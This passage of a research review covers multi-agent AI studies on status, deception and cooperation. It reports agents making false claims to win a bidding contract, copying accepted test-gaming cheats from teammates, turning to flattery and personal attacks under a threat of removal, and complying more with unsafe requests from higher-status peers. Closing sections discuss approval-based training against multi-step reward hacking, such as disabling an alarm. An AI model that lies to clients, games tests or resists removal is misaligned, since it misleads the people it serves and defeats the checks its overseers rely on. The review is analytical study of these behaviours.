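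*Belief in Authority* (2026) found a similar pattern in discussions among several agents. Agents with authoritative roles had more influence mainly because they kept their positions while the others changed theirs. An authoritative role may therefore increase an agent's influence mainly by making that agent less willing to change its position.

### Persuasion and unsafe requests

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, cast six models in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher. In one test, an agent tried to change its partner's mind. In another, it asked for something a model should refuse to provide. The researchers ran each test with the higher-status agent making the attempt and again with the lower-status agent, and had GPT-5 judge the outcomes.

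All six models had more success at persuasion from the higher-status role, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. For GPT-5, the success rate was 18.2 percent from above and 15.7 percent from below. Compliance with unsafe requests was 2.0 to 3.7 points higher when the request came from above. (Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* adds that lower-status agents were more likely to match their partner's language, but the paper did not find a statistically significant difference.)

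Swapping the roles changes both agents, so the gap could come from more forceful bosses as well as more deferential subordinates. The gaps are also small compared with the judge's error rate. Human annotators agreed with the judge about 83 percent of the time on persuasion and 80 percent on compliance. The judge's errors could create a gap if they depend on the speakers' roles, but not if they are random.

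*EAIR* (2026) controls the message better. In 480 episodes, reviewing agents received exactly the same incorrect conclusion about an incident from a vice president, a senior lawyer, an intern or an unlabeled agent. The reviewers closed incidents fastest and consulted less evidence when the conclusion came from the vice president. Because the vice president also controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, we can't tell from this comparison whether the reviewers respected the title or feared the person holding it.

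Vijjini and colleagues also compared models before and after preference tuning, which trains a model toward answers that judges prefer. The tuning did not significantly change how status affected persuasion or compliance in either of the two model families tested. This is some evidence that ordinary training on approval does not make models more deferential to rank. However, the study used existing models and did not vary the training.

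The effects were weaker in larger models, and prompting could nearly eliminate them in GPT-5. When GPT-5 was instructed to show no authority bias, higher-ranked peers persuaded it only 1.8 percent of the time and lower-ranked peers 1.6 percent. The gap closed because hardly any peers could still persuade the model, which would be a poor outcome if their arguments were good.

### Giving up points to stay ahead

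In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would give up points to stay ahead of a peer. A model chose one of four options, each of which gave points to itself and to a named peer. It was then told that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its choice. Finally, it was told which option the peer had chosen, though no peer actually played, and could change again. Combining eight models, seven possible peers, four status messages and four peer moves gave 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables.

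One of the payoff tables appears below, with three scores calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | "Self-first" score | "Gap-focus" score | "Peer-reduce" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this table, the model's lead grows as its own points fall. The paper calls it the "increasing gap" table and wrongly states that earning more points also widens the lead. The name makes sense only if one reads down the options and ignores who is ahead, which gives gaps of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The "decreasing gap" table is named the same way, with gaps of 4, 3, 3 and 1.

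The first score is also mislabeled. The paper describes it as a measure of how much a model prioritizes its own points, but the formula is

self-first score = (most own points available − own points chosen) ÷ (most − fewest own points available).

The score is 0 for the option that earns the most and 1 for the one that earns the least, so it measures how much the model gives up. The researchers applied the formula as printed. In another table, where the model's own points range from 5 to −3, models that always took 4 points scored 0.125, or 1/8.

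If a model values its own points plus *w* times its lead, it should choose A when *w* is below 0.2, B between 0.2 and 2, C between 2 and 3, and D above 3. Choosing C or D therefore shows a strong preference for being ahead, while choosing B could reflect anything from a mild preference to a considerable one. In all three tables, option A gives both players more points than any other option. A model that chooses B instead of A here gets 1 point less, and its peer gets 6 less.

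The results by model come mostly as descriptions:

| Model | Reported behavior |
|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | moved toward options that cut the peer's points, even at a cost to itself |
| Qwen3 | in one transcript, gave up 4 points after an aggressive move by the peer |
| GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash | switched options to balance their own points against the lead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | kept choosing B in the first two tables |
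| Mistral-Small-3.2 | reliably chose B, citing fairness |
| Grok-3-mini | put its own points first |

Llama-4-Maverick looks more envious when the first score is read correctly, because the model was giving up its own points while reducing its peer's. The paper instead attributes this high score to self-interest. Qwen3 gave up 4 points for a lead it could have had by giving up 1, and giving up the other 3 gained it nothing except a lower score for its peer.

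Other interpretations in the paper are less convincing. It calls Mistral cooperative for choosing B, but says that Claude and DeepSeek maximize relative advantage by choosing the same option. It also reports that Claude and DeepSeek cared less about their lead in the second table, but their choices did not change. Their gap-focus score fell because B scores 1.0 in the first table and 0.8 in the second. Arithmetic mistakes can also look like envy. In one transcript, DeepSeek chose the worst option for itself after wrongly reasoning that −3 against −4 would leave the peer a point ahead.

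Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models envy questionnaires designed for people. On one questionnaire, the models' average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a scale from 1 to 7. Gemini called a peer's superior intelligence "infuriating" but gave itself the most modest ratings of any model when compared with an imagined sibling. The researchers acknowledge that models may report emotions they don't have, so the choices in the game are better evidence than these answers.

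### Debating to survive

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary debate among four models with one in which the prompt described a zero-sum game. Only one agent could win, and the loser would "be removed from the platform". The prompt also instructed every agent to put completing the task first.

Another language model scored each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks, which together make up the "over-competition" score. The quality column shows accuracy for search questions with known answers and factuality for the other two tasks. In some debates, a "fair judge" commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

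| Task | Debate | Quality | Debates that drifted off topic | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | ordinary | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| | survival | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | survival with fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | ordinary | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | survival | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | survival with fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | ordinary | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
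| | survival | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| | survival with fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

Over-competition rose in every task, and it rose most in tasks with no correct answer to settle the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most, while Claude Opus 4 used the most inflammatory language. The survival prompt also reduced quality, but debates on the open research questions drifted less.

These results cannot be attributed to rank alone, because the prompt introduced a single winner, an evaluator and a threat of removal at once. Threatening to remove the whole group for a poor joint answer would keep the threat without the rivalry, which could help separate their effects.

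The models responded to how they would be judged as well as to the presence of rivals. A fair judge reduced over-competition in all three tasks, though accuracy on the search questions fell to 0.10. A biased judge, which favored certain agents regardless of what they wrote, led to more flattery.

### Lying to win a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models bid for contracts in a simulation called the Bidding Arena. In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for no more than $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other charges at least $6,500. Each bidder is told its own limits, but the client receives only what the bidders write. A separate auditor, GPT-4o, compares their statements with the private facts and counts the false claims.

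Even when the prompt did not mention lying, bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of single-message sessions. When the prompt explicitly allowed deception, this rose to between 90 and 98 percent. Human reviewers largely agreed with the auditor about which messages were deceptive.

The researchers then let each agent review a session and rewrite its own instructions, without changing the model's weights. In sessions where the prompt did not mention lying, the average number of false claims rose for all six models, including from 3.46 to 3.92 for GPT-5. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no rare alternative can displace once a population has adopted it. But the agents revised their instructions only once, and the researchers did not test whether a few honest agents could succeed in a population of liars.

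It is unclear what the large increases in win rate after the revision mean, because the client had to choose one of two bidders, yet the highest win rates for the two positions in the single-message test add up to only 20 percent. Agents guided toward honesty sometimes had high win rates, but this is not evidence that honesty helps them win, because Gemini and Kimi made over five false claims per session under that guidance, more than they made after revising freely.

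The experiment also lacks a test without a rival bidder. A lone bidder that couldn't meet the client's deadline would also have a reason to lie, so the high rate of deception may come from the impossible requirements and a client that cannot check claims, rather than from the rival.

### Why shared goals can come with more lies

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues varied how competitive the goals of GPT-5.4 agents were in a simulation where the agents gather resources and talk freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65 percent of their messages, compared with 21.65 percent for those with competing goals and 19.31 percent for mixed groups.

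These percentages count only messages that agents sent, and the competitive agents often kept quiet and hoarded resources. If aligned and competitive agents each had 1,000 chances to speak, and the aligned agents used all of them while the competitive agents used half, the aligned agents would send about 287 deceptive messages and the competitive agents about 108. In the actual data, the difference was also much larger per opportunity (2.22 standard deviations) than per message (0.65).

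Counting messages also misses plans that agents carry out by saying nothing. Premeditated rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by about four to one among competitive agents, and the ratio was roughly reversed among aligned agents. Across the groups, 61 to 93 percent of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents planned to withhold information. The results suggest that aligned agents told more lies, but don't establish whether they were more or less honest overall. Withholding counts as deception only if it gives someone a false belief, for example when others take silence to mean that an agent has nothing to share.

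The 28.65 percent is a share of messages, while the Bidding Arena's 84 to 94 percent is the share of sessions with any false claim, so these figures also can't be compared directly. If each message had an independent 28.65 percent chance of being deceptive, about 82 percent of five-message sessions would contain at least one.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) measures lying by comparing what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they then did. The two differed 44 percent of the time when the rules did not permit lying, and 65 percent of the time when the rules did. Some of these mismatches may not be lies, because the measure also counts agents that announced an attack and then changed their minds.

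### How cheating spreads among teammates

Agents can also influence one another without competing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected the wrong answer. Vaid forbade them to write special code to pass that test and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

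Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled with whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The 94 percent is not the rate for all models.

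The teams produced these cheats themselves, so agents that saw one may also have been working on problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid partly controlled for this by planting a cheat in the record. One accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The figures below are all for GPT-5.6 Luna but come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

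| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One accepted cheat by a teammate | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read and almost always rejected | 34% |

The last row shows that catching cheats isn't enough to stop them from spreading. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. An agent can learn from the rejection that the cheat is unwelcome, but the record still shows a method that works, and every correct program fails the faulty test. The reviewer probably helped, since the rate was far below 96 percent, but agents still cheated more often than those working alone. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected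 cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Learning what the check accepts seems to influence agents more than imitating a peer. Telling agents what the check accepts increased cheating even when no teammate had cheated. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. This resembles reward-seeking, because the agents adjusted to what they believed the grader would accept, although nothing in the experiment rewarded them for doing so.

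Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record later in the same conversation. Seventy percent of them did, compared with 32 percent of the other agents. The difference shrank to 39 versus 32 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

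Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat worked best before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82 percent cheated when it was marked as accepted.

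## Reputation as part of the reward

A reputation records how an agent has treated others, whereas the shared record in Vaid's experiments listed methods that an automatic check had accepted. Agents may see one another's reputations while their rewards stay the same, or each agent's reward may rise and fall with its own reputation. Seeing reputations is sometimes enough to produce cooperation, depending mainly on how much reward an agent gives up by cooperating and whether other agents already respond to reputations.

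### The donation game

In the donation game, an agent can give up c points so that its partner gains b points, where b is larger than c. If b is 5 and c is 1, two agents that help each other gain 4 points each, and two that refuse gain nothing. But refusing saves an agent 1 point whatever its partner does, so agents that meet only once have no reason to help.

Agents have a reason to help others if future partners will learn what they did. An agent that gives something up to help another now earns a good reputation, which makes others more willing to help it later. This is called indirect reciprocity, because the return comes from someone other than the agent that received the help. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) isolates indirect reciprocity by never letting the same two agents meet twice.

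A rule for assigning reputations is called a social norm. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, describe three common ones:

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a partner with a good reputation | good | good | good |
| Refused a partner with a good reputation | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a partner with a bad reputation | good | good | bad |
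| Refused a partner with a bad reputation | bad | good | good |

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a known defector damages its own reputation, so it has little reason to refuse. The other two norms don't lower an agent's reputation for this refusal, and Stern Judging also lowers it for helping a defector.

A good reputation is valuable only if others pay attention to it. Suppose agents meet at random, both decide whether to help, and a reputation reflects only the latest action. If some partners help only agents with good reputations and the rest ignore reputations, then helping a partner in good standing pays only if

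share of partners that respond to reputation × b > c.

This leaves out the slight discount on future rewards. With b = 5 and c = 1, at least a fifth of the partners must respond to reputation.

### Why agents ignore visible reputations

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and colleagues trained groups of ten agents on a game with these payoffs. A central program assigned reputations by Stern Judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation, and their only reward was their payoff in the game.

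When b was 5 times c, models in which agents copy successful peers predicted 70 to 75 percent cooperation, but the learning agents cooperated barely more than they did under a norm that labeled everyone bad. Even when b was 10 times c, their cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

The inequality above helps explain this. Early in training, agents act almost at random, whatever their partners' reputations, so a good reputation earns nothing. Refusing to help saves a point, so the agents learn to refuse everyone. Once they all do, no agent can gain by helping, so untrained agents don't reach the cooperative outcome even though Stern Judging makes it stable.

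*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) also found that knowing their partners' reputations and past actions did not make neural-network agents cooperate. Cooperation did emerge when the agents could punish one another as well.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to seed the population with fixed agents that helped only partners in good standing. Cooperation rose abruptly when the seeds made up 20 percent of the population, the same share the inequality gives. The other agents learned the seeds' rule instead of helping everyone, because under Stern Judging an agent that helps a defector loses its good reputation.

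The second remedy was an "introspective" reward, which partly depends on how an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself:

reward = (1 − w) × payoff from the partner + w × payoff against a copy.

(The paper's printed formula swaps the two weights, but its description of the results fits only this version.) If the agent treats the copy as it treated its partner, helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point in the real encounter and raises it by 4 in the imagined one. With w = 0.6, helping raises the reward by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 points, whatever other agents do.

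This reward alone raised cooperation to at most 75 percent, because agents can't learn from it which label means "good". Stern Judging works just as well with the labels swapped, so some agents helped partners labeled 1 while others helped those labeled 0. Adding a few seeds was enough to settle which label meant "good". With seeds making up 5 percent of the population and w = 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90 percent when b was 5 times c. Neither remedy rewards an agent for its reputation.

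The problem was harder when agents also had to learn how to assign reputations. A randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter and received no reward for it. Even with the introspective reward, half the population had to be seeds for cooperation to reach 80 percent. The agents settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases.

### Ranking agents by what they contribute

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did put standing into the reward. They used Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the river. Their agents received

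reward = own payoff − α × shortfall below the group's average contribution − β × excess above it.

An agent's contribution is how much it has cleaned recently. The weight given to past cleaning falls by 3 percent per step, so it halves after about 23 steps of a 1,000-step game. The average agent had an α of about 2.7 and a β of about 0.18, so the penalty for being one unit below the group average was 15 times the penalty for being one unit above it.

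The formula has the same form as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues studied, but it compares contributions instead of payoffs. An agent that trails in payoff can catch up by fining the leader. A fine doesn't reduce the leader's record of cleaning, so an agent that trails in contribution has to clean more or keep others from cleaning. This reward for relative standing promotes cooperation because it ranks agents by contribution.

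An agent loses the least from the reputation term when it matches the average, so the term does not encourage agents to outdo one another without limit. The term also imposes no penalty when nobody cleans, so the incentive to start has to come from the apples. Once some agents clean, the others have a strong reason to follow, and the agents that started have only a weak reason to stop.

McKee and colleagues trained one population of 120 agents in an identifiable condition, where each agent received data on everyone's contributions. They trained another in an anonymous condition, where each agent received data only on peers within nine squares. They then tested both populations in groups of five. The identifiable groups cleaned more and earned more. These groups also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

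The limited view changed both the agents' information and their reward, because it also limited which contributions counted toward the average. An agent that stayed in the orchard, out of range of the agents cleaning the river, would lose little reward by not cleaning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the information and how much from the reward.

The researchers also had 120 people play in groups of five, under both conditions. Participants' bonuses depended only on their own scores, and they faced a dilemma because a person could collect more apples by leaving the others to contribute, but everyone collected fewer if nobody did. The researchers used a cutoff to decide who counted as a contributor. By that measure, people collected an average of 372 apples when everyone contributed and 110 when nobody did, while a lone non-contributor in a group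 of contributors collected 466.

When each player had a distinct color and everyone could see the contributions, people contributed more, earned more, took more turns and were less territorial. The same four changes appeared among the agents, although turn-taking increased much less among people. The match is some evidence that people care about their standing as contributors, but other motives could produce the same pattern. For example, people may have contributed to avoid fines, since players could fine one another and a distinct color makes someone who shirks easier to remember and fine.

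### Letting agents judge one another

In McKee and colleagues' experiment, the designers decided that cleaning was what counted. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents work out for themselves what to reward. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each agent played a game with its four neighbors and then rated each of them from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation was a running average of the ratings it received. The method, called LR2, used the reward

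reward = game payoff × [β + (1 − β) × reputation].

With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its full payoff, and one with a reputation of 0 keeps half.

This can change which action is best. In one of the games, two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn 0. If only one agent cooperates, it loses 0.3 and the defector earns 1.3. Defecting is always better under these payoffs. Now suppose cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating still earns 1, but defecting earns only 0.65. Against a defector, cooperating loses 0.3 and defecting earns 0, so the best action is to do what the neighbor does.

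Clusters of cooperators can therefore survive, as Ren and colleagues observed. Cooperation fell at first, while agents were learning to rate one another, and then spread from the remaining clusters.

Agents learned to give ratings that would change their neighbors' behavior in their own favor. The training also penalized them for disagreeing with others who rated the same agent. The printed formula for the first goal always sums to zero over an agent's neighbors, so the program presumably applies it to each neighbor separately. Defectors had average reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 in the hardest of the games examined in detail. A small penalty for disagreement worked best. When the temptation to defect was strongest, giving agreement as much weight as payoff produced the least cooperation.

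Ren and colleagues also ran a version in which agents saw reputations but earned only their game payoffs. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated after training.

| Training | Weaker temptation (1.1 for defecting, −0.1 for being exploited) | Stronger temptation (1.3 and −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neighbors' past actions, no reputations | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sees reputations, earns only the game payoff | 0.95 | 0.00 |
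| Sees reputations, payoff scaled by reputation (LR2) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the temptation was weak, letting agents see reputations was almost enough for cooperation. When the temptation was strong, scaling the reward raised cooperation from none to almost complete. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that rewarding reputation has an effect beyond that of making it visible.

It is less clear what the agents were rewarded for. Lin and colleagues found that the published code by default adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff instead of scaling the payoff, which creates a much stronger incentive. With the stronger temptation, an agent surrounded by four defectors loses 1.2 points by cooperating, but a rise in reputation from 0 to 1 would add 4. Cooperating would then increase the agent's total reward even without other cooperators nearby, as long as its neighbors rated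 cooperation highly. If the published results came from the default setting, the agents were rewarded largely for good ratings.

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in the scaled version, which is that reputation multiplies losses as well as gains. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the cooperator loses 0.3 if its reputation is 1 but only 0.15 if its reputation is 0, so the agents with the highest reputations lose the most by helping a defector.

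### Cooperation without a reputation bonus

In COOPER, a method developed by Song and colleagues, agents learn from game payoffs both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. They aren't rewarded for having a good reputation. An extra training term pulls their ratings toward their neighbors' average, which encourages agreement but not good conduct. Groups of ten agents trained together cooperated more than LR2 agents, while agents without any reputation system learned to defect. Removing gossip lowered cooperation, and removing ratings based on the agents' own experience prevented it.

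When every agent could gossip with every other, the agents tended to help partners they had previously refused and refuse those they had previously helped, so they had not simply learned to help those with good records. This looks more like taking turns than punishing defectors.

Lin and colleagues studied a single learner joining a population that already follows fixed norms. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble in this setting because the benefit of a donation arrives later, from other agents, and is mixed with the effects of many other choices. In their method, the learner watches the other agents' public behavior and builds a model of how each one donates and gives ratings. It simulates whole episodes with these models and uses calculus to calculate how a slightly larger donation would change its rating, its later partners' donations, and finally its own payoff.

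For example, suppose that the learner loses 1 point by donating one more unit, and that this raises its reputation by 0.1. If each of five later partners donates 0.8 units more for each unit of reputation, the learner receives 5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.4 extra units. If each donated unit is worth 5 points to the recipient, the learner gains 2 points and loses 1, so training pushes it to donate more. Under Stern Judging, donating to a partner with a bad reputation would lower the learner's own reputation, so training pushes it to donate less to such partners. The learner can therefore learn to discriminate between partners without any bonus for a good reputation.

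In one test, the learner had to work out both when to donate and how to rate others. It reached 99 percent of the payoff that Lin and colleagues used as their standard for full cooperation. LR2 and a widely used learning method without a reputation reward both learned to donate almost nothing.

An agent therefore doesn't need a reputation bonus if others already respond to its reputation and it can work out the consequences. The seeded experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues supports this, since once a fifth of the population discriminated, the other agents learned to do so from game payoffs alone. Without such a group, a reputation reward can help agents get started by making good ratings valuable even while partners still ignore them. But it isn't the only way to start, since COOPER's agents learned to cooperate without fixed partners or a reputation bonus.

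Language models may need less help because they have already learned about reputation from human writing. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Lin and colleagues report that agents sustained cooperation through written gossip. That result depends on what the models already knew, so it provides little evidence about what a reputation reward would teach them.

### Anonymous agents

Reputation gives an agent less reason to help when others might not see its record. In a version of the donation game in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. A bad reputation therefore hurts an agent only when its partner sees it. If every partner responds to the reputations it sees, an agent gains from helping only if q × b > c, where b is what the recipient gains and c is what the helper gives up. With b = 5 and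 c = 1, partners must see reputations more than a fifth of the time.

A trained agent might keep helping below this threshold out of habit. Moving agents trained in the identifiable condition to the anonymous one without further training would test this, but McKee and colleagues tested agents only in the condition they were trained in. Their human groups played in both conditions and contributed less when anonymous.

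Even that test would not have shown how the agents behave when unobserved. The anonymous condition limited what an agent could see of its peers, and its reward depended on how its contribution compared with the ones it could see. Whether its peers could see the agent's own contribution didn't enter its reward directly. A better test would hide an agent's record from its peers while leaving its own view unchanged. (How approval-trained language models act when they believe nobody is grading them is a related question for a later section.)

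### False and bought ratings

Most of these experiments assume that reputations are accurate. Dasgupta and Musolesi, for example, assume that gossip is complete and honest. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), by contrast, learning agents form different opinions from limited observations and pass them on through a changing network. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), language models choose whether to gossip about a partner and whom to tell. Researchers could use either setting to test what happens when some agents lie.

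Lin and colleagues provide some evidence on how self-interest affects ratings. Their learner chose its ratings only to increase its own payoff. One kind of partner donated generously when its reputation was high and held back when it was low, so the learner could benefit by rating it highly. When no two agents met more than once, the learner gave the same rating regardless of what the other agent had done, and its payoff fell from 99 to 79 percent of the full-cooperation standard. The learner was not rewarded for lying, but it had little to gain from informative ratings.

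Rewarding raters for agreement doesn't solve this problem. In LR2, raters can agree perfectly by all giving every agent the same score, even if that score is inaccurate.

Competition for partners gives agents another reason to distort reputations. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that when agents choose partners by reputation, they may unfairly punish cooperators to look better by comparison. An agent's rank then matters as well as its own record, so it can gain by sabotaging a rival's reputation.

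Reputations are also easier to fake when new identities are easy to create. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, observe that one owner could run many software agents and use them to manipulate ratings or generate artificial business. Their mathematical model leaves this out and focuses on how an agent can earn a good reputation honestly and then exploit it.

### Building a record in order to exploit it

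In the basic donation game, an agent earns less by exploiting a good reputation than by cooperating if all the other agents follow Stern Judging. Suppose an agent in good standing accepts help worth 5 points but refuses to give any. In the next round its partner refuses to help it, and it must give up 1 point to restore its reputation. It earns 4 points over the two rounds, while an agent that cooperates in both earns 8.

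This changes when a better reputation brings larger opportunities. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a software agent with a good reputation handles more of its customers' money. It can earn an honest fee, or take the money and start again under a new identity or with a damaged reputation.

Suppose an agent handles $100 in each period and earns a 5 percent fee. If it stole 80 percent of the money and spent $10 on a new identity, it would keep $70, equal to 14 periods of honest fees. Ignoring discounting and the cost of doing good work, theft pays if the agent can rebuild its business before it loses that much income. If its reputation grows until it handles $200 per period, the agent has more fee income to lose, but its gain from theft also rises to $150, or 15 periods of fees.

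Gatta and colleagues consider requiring the agent to put down a deposit, which it loses if it cheats. In the $100 example, a deposit of half the money the agent handles would reduce the gain from stealing to $20, or four periods of fees. But deposits tie up money, which makes honest work less profitable. Customers can also make theft less attractive by giving little business to agents with short records, because a new identity then takes longer to become valuable.

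Experiments with learning agents have found milder forms of exploitation. When Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent in a group with two agents that always cooperated, it helped those two slightly less often than it helped partners that responded to its reputation. According to the researchers, it did not exploit them more because always refusing to help them would have damaged its reputation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version of Lin and colleagues' experiment, the learner exploited partners in good standing to get the highest payoff in the game.

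Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that when a public reputation reflects only an agent's latest action, an agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit it. They say an earlier study with such reputations did not explore this possibility. Most of the experiments described here would not reveal a long-term plan to betray others, because in them the possible gain from a single betrayal stays about the same however good an agent's reputation is, and agents can't return under a new name.

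A better test would let the stakes grow with reputation and allow agents to buy a new identity. Researchers could then compare agents rewarded only for their payoff with agents also rewarded for their reputation. The second group would have more to lose by cheating if new identities started with a low reputation, but could lose very little if they started with an average one.

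## Rewarding an overseer's forecast instead of the outcome

An overseer can predict how useful an action will be, and training can use that forecast as the reward. The agent then has less reason to arrange later events in its own favor, because those events don't change the reward for its earlier actions. In small experiments, this has stopped agents from learning to cheat in ways that take several steps. It doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as giving a misleading answer.

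### From human praise to approval-directed agents

An early method of this kind is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. A person rates the agent's actions, and the agent learns to take the action with the highest expected rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that such an agent can ignore later rewards because a person's rating already accounts for an action's later consequences, whereas an ordinary reward covers only its immediate result. For example, a person who sees that a robot is walking toward a parcel can rate the step highly before the robot has delivered anything. Agents trained with later methods that built on TAMER learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

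In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents as a safer alternative to agents that pursue goals. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It may still carry out long projects, but only because the overseer would approve of each step.

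Christiano argued that mistakes are less dangerous in an approval-directed agent. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because being corrected would keep it from reaching that goal. An approval-directed agent has a reason to hide an error only if its overseer would approve of hiding it. An overseer who rates actions carelessly would make the agent careless but not hostile.

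The drawback is that the agent only does what looks good to its overseer. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are best, even if it could find better ones. The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, while the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that will collapse, the expected rating falls to about −9, and the agent looks for another route.

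### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a training method for multi-step tasks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic because training credits each action only with the reward for that step. That reward includes the overseer's approval, which is non-myopic because it takes into account how much the overseer expects the action to help with the rest of the task.

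At step i, the agent is in situation sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. The two methods train it to maximize different quantities:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + average of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … to the last step]

MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r is the reward for a step and γ is the discount on later rewards. In MONA, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval.

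Ordinary training and MONA can both produce agents that act with foresight, but the foresight has different sources, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post also titled *MONA*. Ordinary training passes later rewards back to the actions that led to them, so it can discover long plans that no human understands. MONA encourages a long plan only if the overseer sees why each step is useful.

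MONA is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through two or more steps that would not have been enough separately, rather than through a single undesired action. For example, an agent might disable an alarm and then do something that the alarm would have caught. Ordinary training reinforces disabling the alarm because it makes a later reward possible, but MONA does not reinforce a step for that reason.

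### What each agent has an incentive to control

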